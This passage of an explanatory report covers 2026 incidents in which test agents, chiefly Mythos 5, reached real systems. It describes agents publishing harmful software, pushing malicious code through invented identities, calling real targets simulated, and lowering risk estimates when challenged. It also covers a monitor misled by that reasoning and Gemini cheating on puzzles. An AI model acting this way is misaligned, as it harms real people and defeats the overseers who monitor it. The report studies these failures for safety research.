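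This resembles the way models defend errors that they can recognise in a separate conversation, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The researchers asked the copies outright whether the outputs looked real, while the 1% counts remarks the model made unprompted. The copies also did not see the instruction that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to doubt that the outputs were real. A fairer test would show each copy the original instructions along with one output. Still, the model called most of the outputs simulated, so it did more than fail to comment.

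Anthropic paused the record of the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, around action 70 of 1,881, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

The lowest figures came after the scaffold replaced the model's earlier history with a summary. After a second summary, acknowledgement jumped to about 40% before settling near 30%. The first summary may have kept the conclusion that the internet was simulated but dropped the doubts, while the second may have dropped some of the model's repeated assertions. This is a guess, because the run had only two summaries and the figures moved in opposite directions after them. Restarting the run with several different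 summaries of the same history would test this explanation.

Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of those the researchers described as private notes. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When a researcher asked why it was going ahead despite this risk, it lowered the estimate to 1 to 2% or less without any new evidence. When Mythos 5 faced a question like this after admitting some risk, it claimed certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

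### Changing the evidence

The researchers used resampling to test whether the model's stated belief affected its actions. In one test, they restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to its plan and edited the preceding tool output to make the internet look more real. The share of reruns in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, roughly the same as without the edit.

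When a blunter edit to the output included a line stating that the address was a live host on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original way of publishing the package. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

Reminders also worked better when they were recent. The researchers inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. Without this reminder, Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". Within a few turns, an agent's own activity can override a correct instruction that is still in its context window.

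Anthropic also looked for signs of what the model believed in its activations, using a tool that turns them into written descriptions. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the tool described something real. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down, but the tool's descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic considers the evidence weak.

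### Why the internal model stopped

Later tests suggest that the internal model's decision to stop, the most reassuring part of the July disclosure, was partly luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and a model that has just justified carrying on might justify it again.

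Even so, the model responded to evidence about what was real. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, but it stopped every time they began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real.

The model had also misread much of the earlier evidence. Separate copies of it judged 66% of the evidence from its long deliberation to be signs of the real internet, whereas the model had judged only 31% that way in the original run. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. Yet when they then asked about its reasoning, it admitted at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% it changed its conclusion and said the environment was real. Mythos 5 was much less likely to admit bias.

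The internal model may have kept looking for targets partly because it had no acceptable way to give up. In one test, the researchers added a command for ending an impossible task and promised the model no penalty for using it. The model then ended the task in every rerun, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

In the original run, the early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but a set-up error stopped its command for abandoning the task from working. It tried to give up seven more times. It never said that its surroundings were simulated, but it assumed that the machines it found belonged to the exercise. It considered that they might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning passages.

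### When the belief was about permission

Opus 4.7 also usually recognised that the systems were real. When Anthropic asked whether the target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the company's systems. It often guessed that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

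More evidence that the company was real made little difference. The model acted against the target in about 69% of unedited reruns, and in about 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, mostly for actions that only read information. A direct message prohibiting access cut it to zero.

The models therefore gave different reasons for similar actions:

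| Model | What it said about the systems it entered | What reliably stopped it in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | They belonged to the exercise | Not tested |
| Opus 4.7 | They were real but included in the exercise | A message prohibiting access |
| Mythos 5 | They were simulated | For its original plan, a line stating that the host was real |
| Internal research model | They were in a replica of the internet | A statement in its own reasoning that the environment was real |

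### False belief or motivated reasoning

The July explanation is still somewhat persuasive. The people running the test had given the models false information, and a realistic exercise is meant to look real. Mythos 5 also abandoned its original plan when a line of text left no doubt that its targets were real, which should not have happened if it had been wholly indifferent to whether they were.

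But enough contrary evidence should outweigh a false instruction. Suppose the instructions make a simulation 1,000 times more likely than the real internet, and each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent signs would bring the odds to about even. A model that compares each sign separately with the original odds of 1,000 to 1 could dismiss all ten.

The signs that the internet was real are not fully independent, because a good enough copy would produce all of them. The theory of a perfect replica is convenient because it can explain any result, much like Gemini 2.5 Pro's theory of an intelligent adversary. But copying the whole internet for one exercise would be extremely difficult, so the theory should have seemed unlikely from the start. Mythos 5 also never tested its surroundings systematically after reaching the internet, although it spent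 hundreds of actions trying to get an email address and a phone number.

Honest uncertainty would not excuse what Mythos 5 did either. Even if it believed there was only a 5% chance that its target was real, publishing harmful software was reckless. The model seems to have needed near certainty that a target was real before it would stop, when reasonable doubt that the target was simulated should have been enough. This may best explain why stronger evidence changed what the model said in the test but not what it did.

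Two other findings suggest motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 lowered its estimate of the risk when the estimate became an argument for stopping, and it admitted more in a supposedly private note. Something other than the evidence seems to have affected its answers. But a challenging question might also push a model to defend what it has already written, even if it has no stake in continuing. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

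The excuses in the table differ, but they all allowed the models to continue. This is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it might seem, because Anthropic was searching for runs that ended in unauthorised access. If a model recognised the real internet and stopped before entering anyone's systems, its run would not have counted as an incident, so convenient beliefs are bound to be overrepresented in this set.

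Mythos 5 might also assume that systems are simulated whenever it is unsure, regardless of what that assumption allows it to do. An experiment could separate this from motivated reasoning by giving the model a task that it could continue only if the systems were real, such as reporting a genuine fault to a company. Motivated reasoning would lead it to call the systems real, so calling them simulated would suggest a general tendency. Anthropic does not describe such a test.

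Anthropic tested a monitoring model, meant to detect sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, on the record of the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 50% of actions without access to the chain of thought but only about 1% with it, because Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to classify the actions as allowed.

### What training may have taught the models

Much of a model's training takes place in simulated environments, so a model that guesses it is in a simulation is often correct. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 used this guess to justify reckless or dishonest actions in about 0.025% of its practice episodes in reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. Some of these tasks had faults that made the intended solution unavailable. In one, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox, a closed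 test environment.

The model was right that the websites in these tasks were simulated. But it was practising an argument that would be dangerous if it ever mistook a real website for a simulated one. The behaviour became less common during Mythos 5's training, which is some evidence that the rewards were not steadily reinforcing it.

Anthropic may have made matters worse late in development by leaving deliberately impossible tasks out of Mythos 5's training. It had trained one version with some of these tasks, rewarding the model on them only for accepting failure, but released a version trained without them because employees found the released version much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on a broader set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with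 4.1 for the released model.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The test software actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures do not measure how often the models would act this way in ordinary use. The 82% figure is also separate from the rate at which Mythos 5 repeated its original actions when Anthropic restarted the recorded run.

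In every harmful run, the model said that at least part of the situation was fake. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The test was a simulation, so the models were right to call things fake, and the results cannot show whether the newer models would have recognised a real system.

### Gemini in environments that looked contrived

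Google DeepMind found that whether a model behaves better when it realises it is being tested depends on what kind of test it thinks it is in. Researchers gave Gemini three sets of tasks in which it could act unethically. In one task, a clinic needed complete patient records to pass an audit, but some data were missing, so Gemini could either invent the data or let the clinic fail. Another model read Gemini's full reasoning and classified what Gemini thought was happening.

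Gemini acted unethically almost as often when it clearly believed the situation was contrived as it did overall. It behaved better when it suspected a trap or an ethics test, and worse when it thought it was solving a puzzle or taking part in a simulation without real consequences. In its reasoning, it often described the tasks as capture-the-flag challenges, the kind of task Anthropic's models were actually doing when they reached the real internet.

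The study found an association between the belief and the behaviour but did not establish that the belief caused the behaviour. Google DeepMind thinks a causal link is plausible and doubts that Gemini invented the puzzle as an excuse. Such tests usually judge a model by its actions, so an excuse in its reasoning would not help it pass.

That argument is weaker when a monitor reads the agent's reasoning, as Mythos 5's effect on Anthropic's monitor shows. Even if a model isn't trying to persuade anyone else, an excuse could also affect its behaviour by becoming part of the text it continues from.

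In one Google DeepMind task, Gemini had to find a secret number from hints that were wrong 30% of the time, and was told not to cheat. Telling it that it could submit −1 if it failed reduced cheating somewhat, but it still often looked up the answer or found another way around the puzzle. Anthropic's internal model had always taken a similar option to give up, so offering one may help some models much more than others.

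### The UK case with deliberate internet access

Part of the July explanation does not apply to a case at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

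In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The identities were a disguise, so they are not evidence that the agent had mistaken itself for a person.

An agent could still have made an honest mistake about what was real, because the network it was supposed to enter was simulated but the internet around it was real. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 wrongly assumed the outside project belonged to its target. In some runs, a set-up error had also led the agent to believe the task could not be solved within its limits. But AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

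In August, AISI described its evidence about the agent's beliefs as a "mixed picture". On 23 October, it published a follow-up alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to Infobae, Mythos 5 had reasoned that the people maintaining the project were part of the simulation, but described other users in the same conversation as real. A false belief that the whole internet was simulated cannot explain that distinction. It looks more like the agent called people simulated when it needed an excuse.

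Timing again made a large difference. When Anthropic restarted the run before the attack and edited the model's notes to warn that real people could be harmed, the model attacked in 13% of reruns, down from 83%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of reruns, and in 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic thinks the model's own progress notes had convinced it that its approach was valid. The model may have come to treat a note that a step had worked as evidence that the step was allowed.

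In AISI's experiments, by contrast, telling the model that its target was a real person outside the test did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. Both findings could be true if Anthropic's warning worked because it came early, or because it appeared in notes that the model treated as its own. Kumari (2026) adds in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often acknowledged that it would cause harm and continued anyway. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation explains those cases poorly.

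In reruns from the same point, Mythos 5 attacked 83% of the time and three other models did so 0 to 13% of the time, according to Kumari. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, the models might behave worse when they think nobody is testing them.

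Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the summer's incidents as one kind of failure. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic's had internet access by accident and AISI's had it on purpose. In his view, the common failure was a lack of monitoring.

### METR's investigation

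Anthropic's assessments are of its own models. In September, it announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, would independently investigate the four incidents. Anthropic agreed to give METR broad access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI said it also intended to have METR review its case.

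The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks such an investigation should trace how an agent's reasoning developed, identify the "motives" behind its behaviour and look for their origin in training. METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, so they can repeat Anthropic's resampling tests and try new ones.

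METR does not appear to have published findings on these incidents by early November 2026. Its report of 5 November examines how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this work as separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.
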